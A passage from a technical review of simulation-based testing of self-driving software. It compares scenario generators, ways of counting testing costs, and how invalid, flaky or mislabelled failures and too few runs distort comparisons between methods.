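Parashar and Fan automate an earlier step, choosing which situations to test. They began with 2,295 US crash reports on automated vehicles and kept the 235 that included a description and involved only movements their simulator could easily reproduce. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 20 groups, and the language model GPT-5.2 wrote one scenario for each group. They used the scenarios to test a simple driving model that follows fixed rules.

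Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the intended road type, vehicle movements and presence or absence of roadworks. Four of the 20 ended in a collision at the first attempt. The language model adjusted each of the other 16 once to make it more dangerous, and the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank in 14 of them.

All four initial collisions happened in scenarios with roadworks, including one in which the language model had added the roadworks by mistake. Parashar and Fan observed that the driving model reacted poorly to small obstacles and often hit traffic cones, so the four collisions may reflect a single weakness. Even a perfect search of a template with only cars would not have found this weakness.

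Here too, a choice about sampling raised the failure rate, and the grouping probably mattered as much as the crash reports themselves. Only 9 of the 235 reports involved roadworks, so a random sample of 20 would have included fewer than one on average. Because each group supplied one scenario regardless of its size, three of the 20 scenarios were meant to have roadworks.

The experiment measured failures, but it had no random or expert-written tests for comparison. Its tests also did not always match real crashes, because the language model replaced some crashes that were the other driver's fault with plausible alternatives and invented the details when a report contained nothing useful.

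### Scenarios aimed at a diagnosed weakness

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios from the tested software's own failures instead of written records. It examines which parts of the camera image influenced each driving decision, how uncertain the decision was and how abruptly the controls changed. One language model uses this evidence to diagnose the failure, and another designs similar scenarios. In one example, the software detected a car coming the wrong way but braked only at the last moment. SPHINX then generated scenarios that required earlier braking and used them to retrain the software.

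Do and colleagues measured how well driving systems performed after this retraining, not how many failures SPHINX found. They tested four systems on the same set of dangerous scenarios. Before retraining, the systems completed 22% to 37% of the scenarios without an infraction. The systems completed 42% to 54% after retraining with scenarios from ChatScene and 58% to 70% with those from LLM-Attacker, two existing generators based on language models. With SPHINX, they completed 86% to 93%.

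These large differences may overstate SPHINX's advantage. The shared test set combined scenarios from all the generators, so each retrained system faced some tests from the generator whose scenarios it was retrained on. The comparison included no random or expert-written scenarios. A generator can also be good for training without being good at finding failures, because hundreds of variations on one known weakness may improve the software a lot without showing engineers anything new.

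Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, compared the number of failures found with a random baseline, but for a simulated robot rather than a car. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model proposed layouts and a second criticised them, both running on a single laptop. If the robot failed often enough in a layout, the program requested variations on it; otherwise, it requested something new. People set the thresholds for this decision after a small experiment.

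Each method produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted each layout 50 times. It succeeded in 82.0% of attempts on random layouts with 1 to 10 movable obstacles and 79.6% on those with 5 to 10. The robot succeeded less often and collided more often on the language models' layouts, but these layouts covered less of the room and often had obstacles in regular patterns.

Much of this advantage may come from the larger size of the language models' layouts. These usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random layouts varied in size. A third baseline with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles in random positions would show whether the language models' arrangements were especially difficult or just contained more obstacles and tiles.

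The robot failed more often in the language models' layouts but typically earned a higher total reward there, which puzzled Hodge and colleagues. The size of the layouts may also explain this result. The robot receives one point for each correct tile, so it can earn more in a layout with 20 tiles than in one with 10, even if it makes more mistakes.

| Generator | What the study measured | Comparison |
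|---|---|---|
| Text2Scenario | Runnable scripts and writing time | Four human experts |
| Text2Scenario | Violations by four driving systems | No other set of tests |
| Crash-record generator | Match to template, collisions and gaps | No other set of tests |
| SPHINX | Driving success after retraining | Two other language-model generators |
| Local agentic framework | Failed attempts and collisions by a robot | Two random generators |

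Only Text2Scenario involved human test writers, and it compared how they wrote scripts, not how many failures they found.

### Dividing the work

Experts have the strongest advantage in choosing which situations to test. They can add roadworks or an unlit motorcycle to a template, and they can write a test whose result is easy to interpret against a particular requirement. A search that only varies speeds and distances can't do either. Language models are beginning to do some of this work, but so far they have mostly relied on descriptions, crash reports or rules that people supplied.

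Once a scenario template exists, programs have the advantage because a person cannot try thousands of combinations of speed and timing, and may overlook one that seems harmless. In an emergency-braking trial by Klück and colleagues, a genetic algorithm found many more failing tests than random generation within expert-written scenarios from the Euro NCAP protocol. They concluded that the genetic algorithm complemented combinatorial testing, which combined values from a structured description of the environment. The trial did not include the protocol's original tests as a separate method, so it cannot show how many failures those tests would have found alone.

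A developer can also use the approaches in sequence. Experts or crash records supply the scenario templates, random tests show roughly how often the driving system fails in each one, and guided search concentrates on those where failures are rare. After engineers repair a fault, they can store the failing scenario as a regression test so that the search doesn't have to find it again.

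## Which costs should count against the budget?

Writing a scenario template takes an expert's time, running tests takes computer time, and some searches need a trained model before they can run any tests. Published comparisons usually hold only one of these equal between methods, so a method can look efficient because the budget leaves out most of the work it requires.

### One set of results, three winners

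In an invented example, random generation and two fuzzers test the same driving software until each method has found 50 new failures. Random generation runs on ten machines at once, because its tests do not depend on one another. The fuzzers use each result to choose the next test, so each runs on one machine. The second fuzzer stops uneventful runs early, which halves the average length of its tests but takes a lot of analysis. A simulator step takes 0.09 seconds, and a machine costs $1 an hour.

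| Cost of 50 new failures | Random generation | Fuzzer | Fuzzer with early stopping | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | Fuzzer |
| Simulator steps | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | Early stopping |
| Machine-hours simulating | 25 | 5 | 4 | Early stopping |
| Machine-hours choosing tests | 0 | 1 | 6 | Random generation |
| Wall-clock hours | 2.5 | 6 | 10 | Random generation |
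| Money | $25 | $6 | $10 | Fuzzer |

Each method ranks first in at least one unit. The ranking by money also depends on which costs the tester includes. If an engineer paid $80 an hour spends one hour writing a fitness function for each fuzzer, the fuzzers' costs rise to $86 and $90, and random generation becomes the cheapest method.

### Which unit suits which question

Counting tests suits a researcher who wants to know whether guidance picks better tests. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) note in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* that this count does not depend on the hardware, so other groups can reproduce it. But it treats long and short tests as equal and ignores the time a method spends choosing them.

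When tests differ in length, counting simulator steps, as in the crosswalk trial of adaptive stress testing, is fairer than counting tests. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) counted steps for this reason in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their method finds a collision in a fast, crude simulator and then trains the adversary in a detailed one. Training starts near the end of the recorded collision and gradually moves the starting point back, so many runs are short.

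But a step can take longer in one simulator than in another. In one experiment, using the detailed simulator alone took 44,800 steps to produce a failure. The new method took 19,760 detailed steps and 25,600 fast ones, or 45,360 in total, so it saves time only if a fast step takes less than 98% as long as a detailed one ((44,800 − 19,760)/25,600). In another experiment, it took 18,600 detailed steps and 112,000 fast ones, against the same 44,800, so a fast step had to take less than 23% as long as a detailed one.

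A budget in wall-clock hours suits a developer who has a fixed amount of overnight computing time on known machines, but it is hard to reproduce on other hardware. Of the 14 papers on surrogate models that Nejati and colleagues reviewed, eight measured execution time and two counted tests.

*SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) describes a yearly competition between tools that design roads to make lane-keeping software leave its lane. In 2022, each tool had one hour to generate roads and a separate two hours to simulate them. The organisers measured the simulation budget in simulated seconds, so a slow computer did not reduce the number of tests. On one driving agent, AdaFrenetic used all of its generation time. WOGAN used 3% and could not use the remaining time for more simulation.

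The 2023 competition had a single budget of three hours of real time, so a tool could spend less time choosing tests and produce more of them. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023), WOGAN produced the most roads of the tools testing the same driving agent, 735 per run, and caused 23 failures. The winner, CRAG, produced 278 roads and caused 43 failures. Nearly half of WOGAN's roads were invalid, but it still produced about 400 valid ones, compared with CRAG's 266, so its speed did not make up for choosing tests less well.

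Some simulations are too slow for either kind of trial. Nejati and colleagues discuss a satellite model that takes an hour and a half per run, and they estimate that a full set of experiments would take around 50 years. They instead counted the tests each method needed on faster models and multiplied that number by the slow model's running time. This estimate is reliable only if the fast and slow models need a similar number of tests.

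Money is the only one of these units that can express machines, software licences and salaries as a single total. But prices differ between companies and change quickly, so a published total soon goes out of date. If researchers also list quantities, such as machine-hours and expert hours, readers can apply their own prices.

### Costs often left out

| Cost | How to charge it | Who benefits if it is omitted |
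|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Add the simulations and computing time, divided by the number of campaigns that reuse the model | Surrogates, reinforcement learning, generative models |
| Tuning in preliminary runs | Count the preliminary tests, or give every method the same tuning budget | Methods with many settings |
| Building the scenario template | Add engineering hours to every method that uses the template | Automated methods, when compared with expert-written tests |
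| Other expert hours | Add wages for writing tests and fitness functions | Expert-written tests and searches with hand-written guidance |
| Language-model calls | Add the price and waiting time of every call, including failed attempts | Language-model generators |
| Examining failures | Add the minutes per reported failure, including duplicates | Methods that report many similar failures |

The work needed for training depends on the tester as well as the method. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the log of a driving agent's own training, which the agent's developer already has. The model predicts step by step how a new test would unfold, and the simulator then runs only the most promising tests. With the same number of simulator runs, the best search using this model found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best search using an earlier kind of model. The developer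 does no extra work to collect the data, but an outside tester would have to produce a similar log, which for one parking agent contained 5,099 runs. The budget also leaves out the computing time for training. This probably favours *DreamTest*, since a model that predicts every step should take longer to train than one that predicts only pass or fail.

A method that repeatedly retrains a model is harder to compare with others by number of tests alone. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* left the generative method G-Model out of its efficiency comparison because G-Model retrains in every iteration. A budget in hours would have included the retraining time. In the 12-hour CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues, G-Model ran as many tests as random generation, so its overhead there was small.

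A study may report no tuning effort because nobody tuned the methods. Nejati and colleagues found no extensive tuning in the surrogate papers that measured execution time. Little effort then goes uncounted, but a method may have lost only because its settings were poor. If developers tune their own tool carefully and run the alternatives with default settings, the comparison is biased toward their tool.

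Set-up work can take longer than the tests. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023) describes a search on an industrial system in which 20 tests took about 34 minutes, but configuring the hardware for testing took "significant effort". A company may also have to run tests on its own computers for confidentiality, so it cannot always rent more machines to finish sooner.

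Language-model calls can cost more than simulation. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generators that use GPT-4 or GPT-4o to produce scenarios. Suppose a generator makes three calls per scenario at two cents each, and half of the scripts fail to run. Each usable scenario costs 12 cents in calls, while simulating it for 18 seconds at $1 an hour costs half a cent. The calls become cheap per simulation only if testers run many variations of each script.

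The time spent examining failures may be the largest item left out of the budget. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each crash from the 12-hour CARLA trial, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes would take 48.5 hours to examine, about four times as long as the trial, and random generation's 157 would take about 26 hours. Yet MDPFuzz's crashes were less varied than those from random generation. Automatic grouping would reduce this work, but leaving it out of the budget most favors methods that report many nearly identical failures.

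### Surrogates and SimFusion

A surrogate model saves simulation time by predicting a test's result. In one common design, the search skips the simulator when the prediction is clear enough. Suppose a test fails if the car comes within 1 m of a pedestrian, and the surrogate's predictions are typically off by 0.8 m. If it predicts a gap of 3 m, the likely range is 2.2 to 3.8 m, so the search records a pass without simulating. If it predicts 1.4 m, the likely range extends below 1 m, so the search has to run the test in the simulator.

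In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) make a simpler prediction about whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree on the verdict. They train a classifier to predict this using scenarios run in both simulators. During the search, NSGA-II proposes scenarios, and the classifier estimates the probability of agreement for each. Scenarios with a probability above 0.8 run in the fast simulator, and the rest run in the detailed one. The detailed simulator then checks the failures found in the fast one.

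SimFusion was compared with three other guided searches: one using only the fast simulator, one using only the detailed simulator, and one using a surrogate of the kind just described. All four used the same evolutionary search. The table shows the average number of validated failures over six runs.

| Scenario | Hours per run | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
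| Pedestrian crossing, emergency braking | 3 | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many validated failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate search. In the scenario with a vehicle cutting in, the surrogate raised the average number of tests from 320 to 825 but lowered the number of failures found, probably because its predictions misdirected the search.

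Saved simulation time explains little of SimFusion's lead. In the braking scenario, it ran only 14% more tests than the detailed-only search, but 60% of its tests failed, compared with 21% for the detailed-only search. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator gives the search different information about where failures lie. They credit the classifier with the gain because, on the Autoware driving software used in both the braking and cut-in scenarios, SimFusion found 17% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random. If the 17% applies to the braking scenario, the classifier explains only a small part of the lead there, since random choice found about 211 failures per run, 2.8 times as many as the detailed simulator alone.

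The time per failure in the braking scenario can be calculated from the individual runs. Six three-hour runs found 1,481 validated failures, or one every 44 seconds. Collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours, which raises the figure to 62 seconds when spread over the six runs. Sorokin and colleagues report 99 seconds for the surrogate search, including training.

The paper does not itemise the surrogate search's 99 seconds per failure. The search found 984 failures in 18 hours, so that figure implies about nine hours of training. If its training time were 7.4 hours, the same as SimFusion's, the figure would be 93 seconds. Its training time should arguably be even lower, because it learns only from the detailed simulations. SimFusion would still be ahead, but by less than the published figures suggest.

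Even the 62 seconds exclude the time spent checking failures in the detailed simulator and, apparently, the preliminary runs used to choose settings. The study also has no random-generation baseline, so it cannot show whether any of the four searches was worth using.

### When a one-time cost pays for itself

Let T be the one-time cost in hours, B the length of each campaign in hours, and g the number of failures the trained method finds per campaign divided by the number the baseline finds. After k campaigns, the trained method has used T + kB hours. The baseline could have used all of that time for testing, which is enough for T/B + k campaigns. The trained method is ahead when k × g is greater than T/B + k, which gives

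k > T / [B × (g − 1)].

For SimFusion in the braking scenario, T is 7.4 and B is 3. Compared with the detailed simulator alone, g is 3.24, so the number of campaigns, k, must exceed 7.4/(3 × 2.24) = 1.1. SimFusion therefore makes up for its training time during the second campaign. After one campaign, it has taken 152 seconds per failure, including training, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone. This falls to 98 seconds after two campaigns, 62 after six and 49 after twenty, and approaches 44 as the number of campaigns grows.

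The result is very different against a stronger baseline, choosing the simulator at random. Random choice needs no training, and g is then only about 1.17, so k must exceed 14.5. A developer would therefore need 15 campaigns before the classifier was worth its training data. After six campaigns, random choice would take about 51 seconds per failure and SimFusion 62.

SimFusion also needs more campaigns to make up for its training time when its advantage over the detailed-only search is smaller. In the cut-in scenario, g is 1.38 and each campaign lasts 2.5 hours. If training took 7.4 hours there too, SimFusion would need eight campaigns to overtake the detailed-only search.

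The formula assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate and that the trained model stays accurate. The second assumption is doubtful because the six runs repeated the same search on the same software. Developers normally start a new campaign because the software has changed, and a change can alter where the two simulators agree. If they retrain for every version, k counts only the campaigns run on one version. Even without a software change, the classifier missed failures. These made up 20% of a sample of braking tests that had passed in the fast simulator and never reached the detailed one.

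### Why results at one budget may not hold at another

Training also makes the ranking depend on how long a single campaign runs, as a search's slow start does. If a search trains for two hours and then finds failures twice as fast as random generation, it takes four hours, including training, to find as many failures. A researcher can therefore truthfully report either method as the winner by choosing a budget shorter or longer than four hours.

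Random generation can also overtake the search as a trial runs longer. On the walking robot, Kang and colleagues found fewer crashes with QDFuzz than with random generation after 12 hours. But the area under their curves shows that QDFuzz's running total, averaged over the whole campaign, was higher (about 4,520 compared with 4,040). QDFuzz must have been ahead for part of the time, and it could have won a shorter trial. The same happened on MountainCar. In CARLA, however, QDFuzz found its crashes late, so whether a longer trial helps the search or random generation depends on the task.

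Other differences shrink as the budget grows. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares two ways of dealing with simulations that give inconsistent results. One runs every test several times, and the other averages each result with those of similar tests. Averaging worked better at ordinary budgets, but the two performed similarly at 1,000 simulations. With 20 tests per generation and five runs of each, the repeating search completes ten generations in 1,000 simulations but only two in 200, so it can hardly evolve on a small budget.

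Whether a search method keeps its early lead can depend on the measure. Nejati and colleagues repeated a comparison between NSGA-II and a version that uses decision trees to find regions with many failures. The tree-guided version had the better Pareto front at first, but after five hours the two fronts covered equally large areas. The tree-guided version had still found 2.7 times as many distinct failures (1,733 compared with 639), although two failures counted as distinct even if they differed in only one input value.

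A curve of failures found over time shows how many a method has found at every budget up to the end of the trial. It also shows when one method overtakes another and whether a method is still finding failures at the end. A flat end suggests that more hours would add little, as when CureFuzz ran out of starting scenarios, but if the curve is still rising steeply, the final count depends mostly on when the researchers stopped. The area under the curve is larger when failures are found earlier, but it can't replace the curve because it can hide the point where one method overtakes another.

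The curve should start when training starts, not when the first test runs. *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, a contest for tools that order existing driving tests, separately records initialisation time, ordering time and time to the first fault. With such records, developers can subtract the set-up time if they can reuse a trained model, or include it if they have to train one from scratch.

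## When is a reported failure not a fault of the driving system?

A method's failure count can include reported failures that give engineers nothing to repair. A pedestrian may have run into the side of a stationary car, or the scenario may have been impossible from the start. The oracle may have logged a collision that never happened, or the car may pass the same test on the next run.

Random generation produces reported failures that are not the driving system's fault only as often as they occur in the distribution it samples from. A guided search can produce them far more often, because most fitness functions measure how dangerous a scenario is without considering who caused the danger. If the search minimises the gap between a car and a pedestrian, the easiest solution is to steer the pedestrian into the car. Extreme parameter values, which can make a crash unavoidable, score well for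 the same reason. An oracle error can also give a harmless test a top score, and the search then produces more tests like it.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing can report failures that are not the driving system's fault. In their simulation, two cars approach a crosswalk one behind the other while two pedestrians cross from opposite sides. A test counts as a failure if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, or the second car within half a metre of the first. They set the search to find 25 failures. With the standard reward, in all 25 the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

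The standard reward encourages this because it pays the same for a failure, whoever caused it.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One gives the adversary a higher reward for a failure whose trajectory differs from those already found. To compare two trajectories, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. The table shows the results for the same number of search iterations.

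| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a car that cannot avoid it | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search returned its maximum of 25 failures with each reward, but only the reward for variety produced any that pointed to a weakness in the driving model. With that reward, the pedestrian still caused 60% of the failures, because a pedestrian can reach a stationary car along many different paths.

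The other change addresses blame directly by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that derives safe distances from speeds and braking limits. With the settings Corso and colleagues chose, a car at 11 m/s needs about 9 m to stop. If a pedestrian is already in its path when the distance falls below 9 m, the car must brake hard. If the pedestrian steps into its path when the car is already closer than 9 m, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards the pedestrian. The adversary earns the reward for a collision only if the car broke these rules for more than a set share of the run.

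Corso and colleagues tested this change with one car and one pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 runs from each trained adversary. Under the standard reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. Under the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run.

A car can still drive poorly while following these rules. A careful driver slows down when they see someone at the kerb, but the rules do not require the car to respond until the pedestrian is too close. Corso and colleagues warn that the settings affect which failures the method finds. They also did not run random generation, so their results do not show how many more unavoidable collisions the search produced than random generation would have.

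*Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a simpler approach. Its search minimises the other car's speed as well as the gap between the two cars, on the reasoning that the tested car should be able to avoid a slow vehicle.

### Giving a second driver the same test

Rules about blame need settings for every kind of interaction. Kang and colleagues instead kept only Roach's crashes in scenarios that a second driving agent, CaRL, completed. They could not check directly whether a scenario was possible, because each of their CARLA tests consists of 66 numbers and many combinations may break unwritten constraints. MDPFuzz's 85% lead over random generation in that trial counts only crashes that passed the CaRL check.

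CaRL is the stronger driver, but it still failed 25 of 1,000 random tests (2.5%), compared with 72 (7.2%) for Roach. The check discards every scenario in which both fail. It would discard about 2 of Roach's 72 failures if the two agents failed independently, and 25 (35%) if CaRL failed only where Roach did. The true number is probably in between, since a scenario hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other.

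Published rates suggest the check removed few random crashes. Roach failed 7.2% of the 1,000 preliminary tests, and 6.6% of random tests in the main trial produced a crash that passed the check. If both sets of tests came from the same distribution, the check removed about one crash in twelve. But the 7.2% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

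Some discarded crashes will be real faults. If both agents crash in a scenario that a competent driver could handle, the check wrongly classifies it as impossible. A weakness shared by two independently trained agents may be especially important. This problem probably affects guided search more than random generation, because CaRL's 2.5% failure rate applies to random tests, and a search for difficult scenarios may find ones where CaRL fails much more often.

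The check can also keep crashes that were not Roach's fault. CaRL might drive more slowly, reach the junction two seconds later and never meet the car that hit Roach. It might also run a red light to complete the route, which the oracle in this trial would not flag because it covers only collisions and failure to arrive in time. A tester could run several agents and keep a crash if any of them completes the scenario. That would discard fewer real faults, but it would also increase the chance that an agent completes the scenario by luck.

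### Errors in the oracle

A second driver is little help if the oracle is wrong about what happened. The *Bug2Scenario* audit of flagged DriveFuzz runs gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Of the 169 runs flagged out of 1,000, 13 (8%) had mismatched labels and 19 (11%) had uncertain ones. If the two groups do not overlap, about one flagged run in five had a wrong or doubtful label.

A run can have the wrong label and still contain a real failure, as when a run labelled only "red light" also included a collision. The audit therefore gives more reason to doubt the counts of particular kinds of failure than the total of 169. Wrong labels affect the counts of rare kinds most. Five wrong labels would change the count of 150 red-light violations by 3%, but the count of 23 collisions by 22%.

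The reviewers audited only flagged runs, so the number of failures that the oracles missed among the other 831 runs is unknown. Even if reviewers audited 100 of those runs and found no missed failures, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. That would be about 25 missed failures, more than all the collisions DriveFuzz recorded.

Errors largely cancel out when a tester compares two methods with equal error rates, but unequal rates can decide the result, as the collision-detection setting did in the original MORLOT trial. A 10% lead in automatically counted failures is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked a sample of passing and failing runs from each method.

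A matching label is also weak evidence that a new test has reproduced an old failure. *Bug2Scenario* uses language models to write variations on known failures. Of 180 variations, 94 triggered an oracle, but reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) traced one oracle error to a software bug in a CARLA scenario that let the tested car drive straight through a street barrier. The car did this in all ten runs, but the number of collisions the simulator logged varied from zero to five. A tester who counts collisions could record five failures or none for the same event, one that could not happen on a real road.

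### Failures that disappear on the next run

Software testers call a test flaky if its verdict changes between identical runs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran random tests ten times each on five combinations of simulator and driving system. BeamNG is another driving simulator, and Pylot is a driving system that combines several neural networks with a conventional controller. The ranges cover up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles.

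| Simulator | Driving system | Tests | Share with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot | 1,000 | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser | 100 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

Osikowicz and colleagues found a similar problem in CARLA, where the number of violations changed between runs in 40 of 128 scenarios. Some of these scenarios may still have failed every time. The team used an older version of CARLA than Kang and colleagues did, so the rate in Kang and colleagues' trial may have been lower. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the number of violations didn't change in any of 200 scenarios. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel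 processing among the causes of variation between runs.

A failure that appears in only some runs of a test can still be a fault of the driving system. Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 unstable tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished beneath the car. Many of the others showed plausible variations, such as a car that hit a cyclist in one run and narrowly missed in another. Real traffic varies too, so a system that crashes after a tiny change in timing has a weakness. Transfuser was less stable than Pylot in the same simulator, and Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects small errors that Transfuser passes on to the steering. Removing unstable tests before analysis, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* does, can hide such weaknesses.

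The number of failures depends on whether each test is run once or repeated, and on whether a repeated test must fail once or every time to count. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests on Pylot once each, Pylot broke the rule on distance from other vehicles in 19 of them. When they ran each test ten times, it broke the rule at least once in 66. They report that the verdict for this rule changed between runs in 64 tests, so only about two tests failed all ten times.

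The increase from 19 to 66 failing tests took ten times as many simulations. If 10,000 different tests had been run once each and failed at the single-run rate, about 190 would have failed, so a tester who only wants a high count would find more failing tests by running new tests than by repeating old ones.

The largest increase in the study, from 122 failing tests to 888 on CARLA's autopilot, is hard to accept. More than three quarters of the tests would have to change verdict between runs, but Amini and colleagues report that only 16% did for the same requirement.

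### Failures that disappear in another simulator

A failure can recur on every run in one simulator and never occur in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, treat such failures as invalid. Their method, MultiSim, runs every test in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre, and by a similar distance, in both simulators. They tested three lane-keeping systems with BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if it recurred every time.

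On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for a method that searches separately in two simulators and then swaps their tests. About half of the failures found in a single simulator may therefore depend on that simulator.

These percentages exaggerate MultiSim's advantage, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and only had to recur in one more, while those from a single simulator had to recur in two. The number of valid failures, meaning those that occurred in all three simulators, is a fairer measure. On one driving system, 99% of the failures from MultiSim's best pair of simulators were valid, but no single-simulator search found significantly fewer valid failures than that pair. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures before the check, which made up for the larger share it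 removed. On another system, MultiSim's best pair found significantly more valid failures than two of the three single-simulator searches.

A failure that appears in several simulators may still not be a fault of the driving system, because the simulators may share errors. Udacity and Donkey, for example, run on the same game engine and use similar physics. A real fault may also appear only in the most realistic simulator, so disagreement between simulators does not rule one out.

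Requiring a failure to recur in all five runs is also strict. The table shows how likely a failure is to meet each of three possible rules, if the runs are independent.

| Chance of failing on each run | All five runs fail | At least three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |

The strictest rule has a 41% chance of discarding a scenario in which the car crashes nine times out of ten. The loosest rule keeps nearly half of the scenarios in which the car crashes only one time in ten. Researchers therefore need to choose the rule before they see the results and apply it to every method.

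### Why noise misleads a search, and what repetition costs

Random generation and evolutionary search can both record a result that is due to chance, but evolutionary search also uses that result to choose later tests. Suppose 100 harmless tests each have a 3% chance of producing a near miss because of random variation in timing. About three of them will look dangerous, and the search will then generate variations of those three.

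*Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* measured how much results vary when the same test is repeated, using a scenario where another car ignores a stop sign. In a preliminary check, the researchers ran each of several starting positions 30 times. The smallest gap between the cars varied by up to several metres for the same starting position, and no position led to a collision in all 30 runs. They then ran five versions of the search algorithm NSGA-II for 500 simulations each. The version that did not correct for this variation reported the most dangerous tests. When the researchers ran each version's final tests another 30 times and averaged the results, that lead almost disappeared.

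The trial shows that noise makes a search without protection against it look more effective than it is. Because the trial did not include random generation, it does not show how large this effect is compared with the effect on random tests. MultiSim's trial has the same limitation.

Repeating every test during the search takes a long time. At one to two minutes per simulation, running 1,000 tests once takes 17 to 33 hours, and running each five times takes 83 to 167 hours. Amini and colleagues used a classifier to predict after each run whether a test was unstable, and repeated only the tests it predicted to be unstable. This took between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000, although the most dangerous results it found were somewhat less extreme.

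A tester can save more simulations by repeating only the failed tests after the search has finished. If 5% of tests fail, running each failed test five more times adds 25% to the number of simulations. This removes many false alarms from the final count, but it cannot identify tests that passed only by luck or recover simulations wasted because unreliable results misdirected the search.

### How a twofold lead can disappear

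In a hypothetical example, random generation and a guided search each run 1,000 tests, and the search produces twice as many reported failures. The tester then applies the same four checks to both sets of failures.

| | Random generation | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 60 | 120 |
| Collisions that no driver could avoid | −6 | −42 |
| Impossible scenarios | −3 | −15 |
| Oracle errors | −3 | −9 |
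| Failures that did not recur | −8 | −14 |
| Valid failures | 40 | 40 |

The lead disappears because the valid share is 67% for random generation and only 33% for the search. If the checks had removed a third of the failures from both sets, the search would still have led by 80 to 40. In general,

lead in valid failures = lead in reported failures × (valid share of search / valid share of random generation).

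A tester can estimate both shares from a random sample of each method's failures, without checking all of them.

The checks also take simulation time. If the tester reruns every reported failure five times, random generation needs 1,300 runs in total and the search needs 1,600. With 1,600 runs in total, random generation would find about 49 valid failures, compared with 40 for the search.

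## How many runs and which statistics does a sound comparison need?

Two runs of the same search can find very different numbers of failures, even when every failure is valid. Each run draws different random numbers, and a lucky mutation early on can affect the rest of the run. A comparison therefore has to show that the difference between two methods is larger than chance variation between runs would explain.

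Software engineers usually follow a 2014 guide to randomised algorithms by Arcuri and Briand. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) restates the guide's advice to run each method enough times, compare the results with a Mann–Whitney U test, report an effect size, and correct for multiple comparisons. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the results, so it does not assume that they follow a bell curve.

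Many researchers skip these steps. Klees and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* that 17 of 32 papers on software fuzzing did not mention the number of runs. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 later fuzzing papers in *SoK*. Of these papers, 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs per method, and 63% included no statistical test.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

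In the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes per run (standard deviation 160) and random generation averaged 157 (standard deviation 7). If the MDPFuzz results follow a bell curve, a researcher who ran each method once would have about a 20% chance of finding more crashes with random generation, even if MDPFuzz is better on average.

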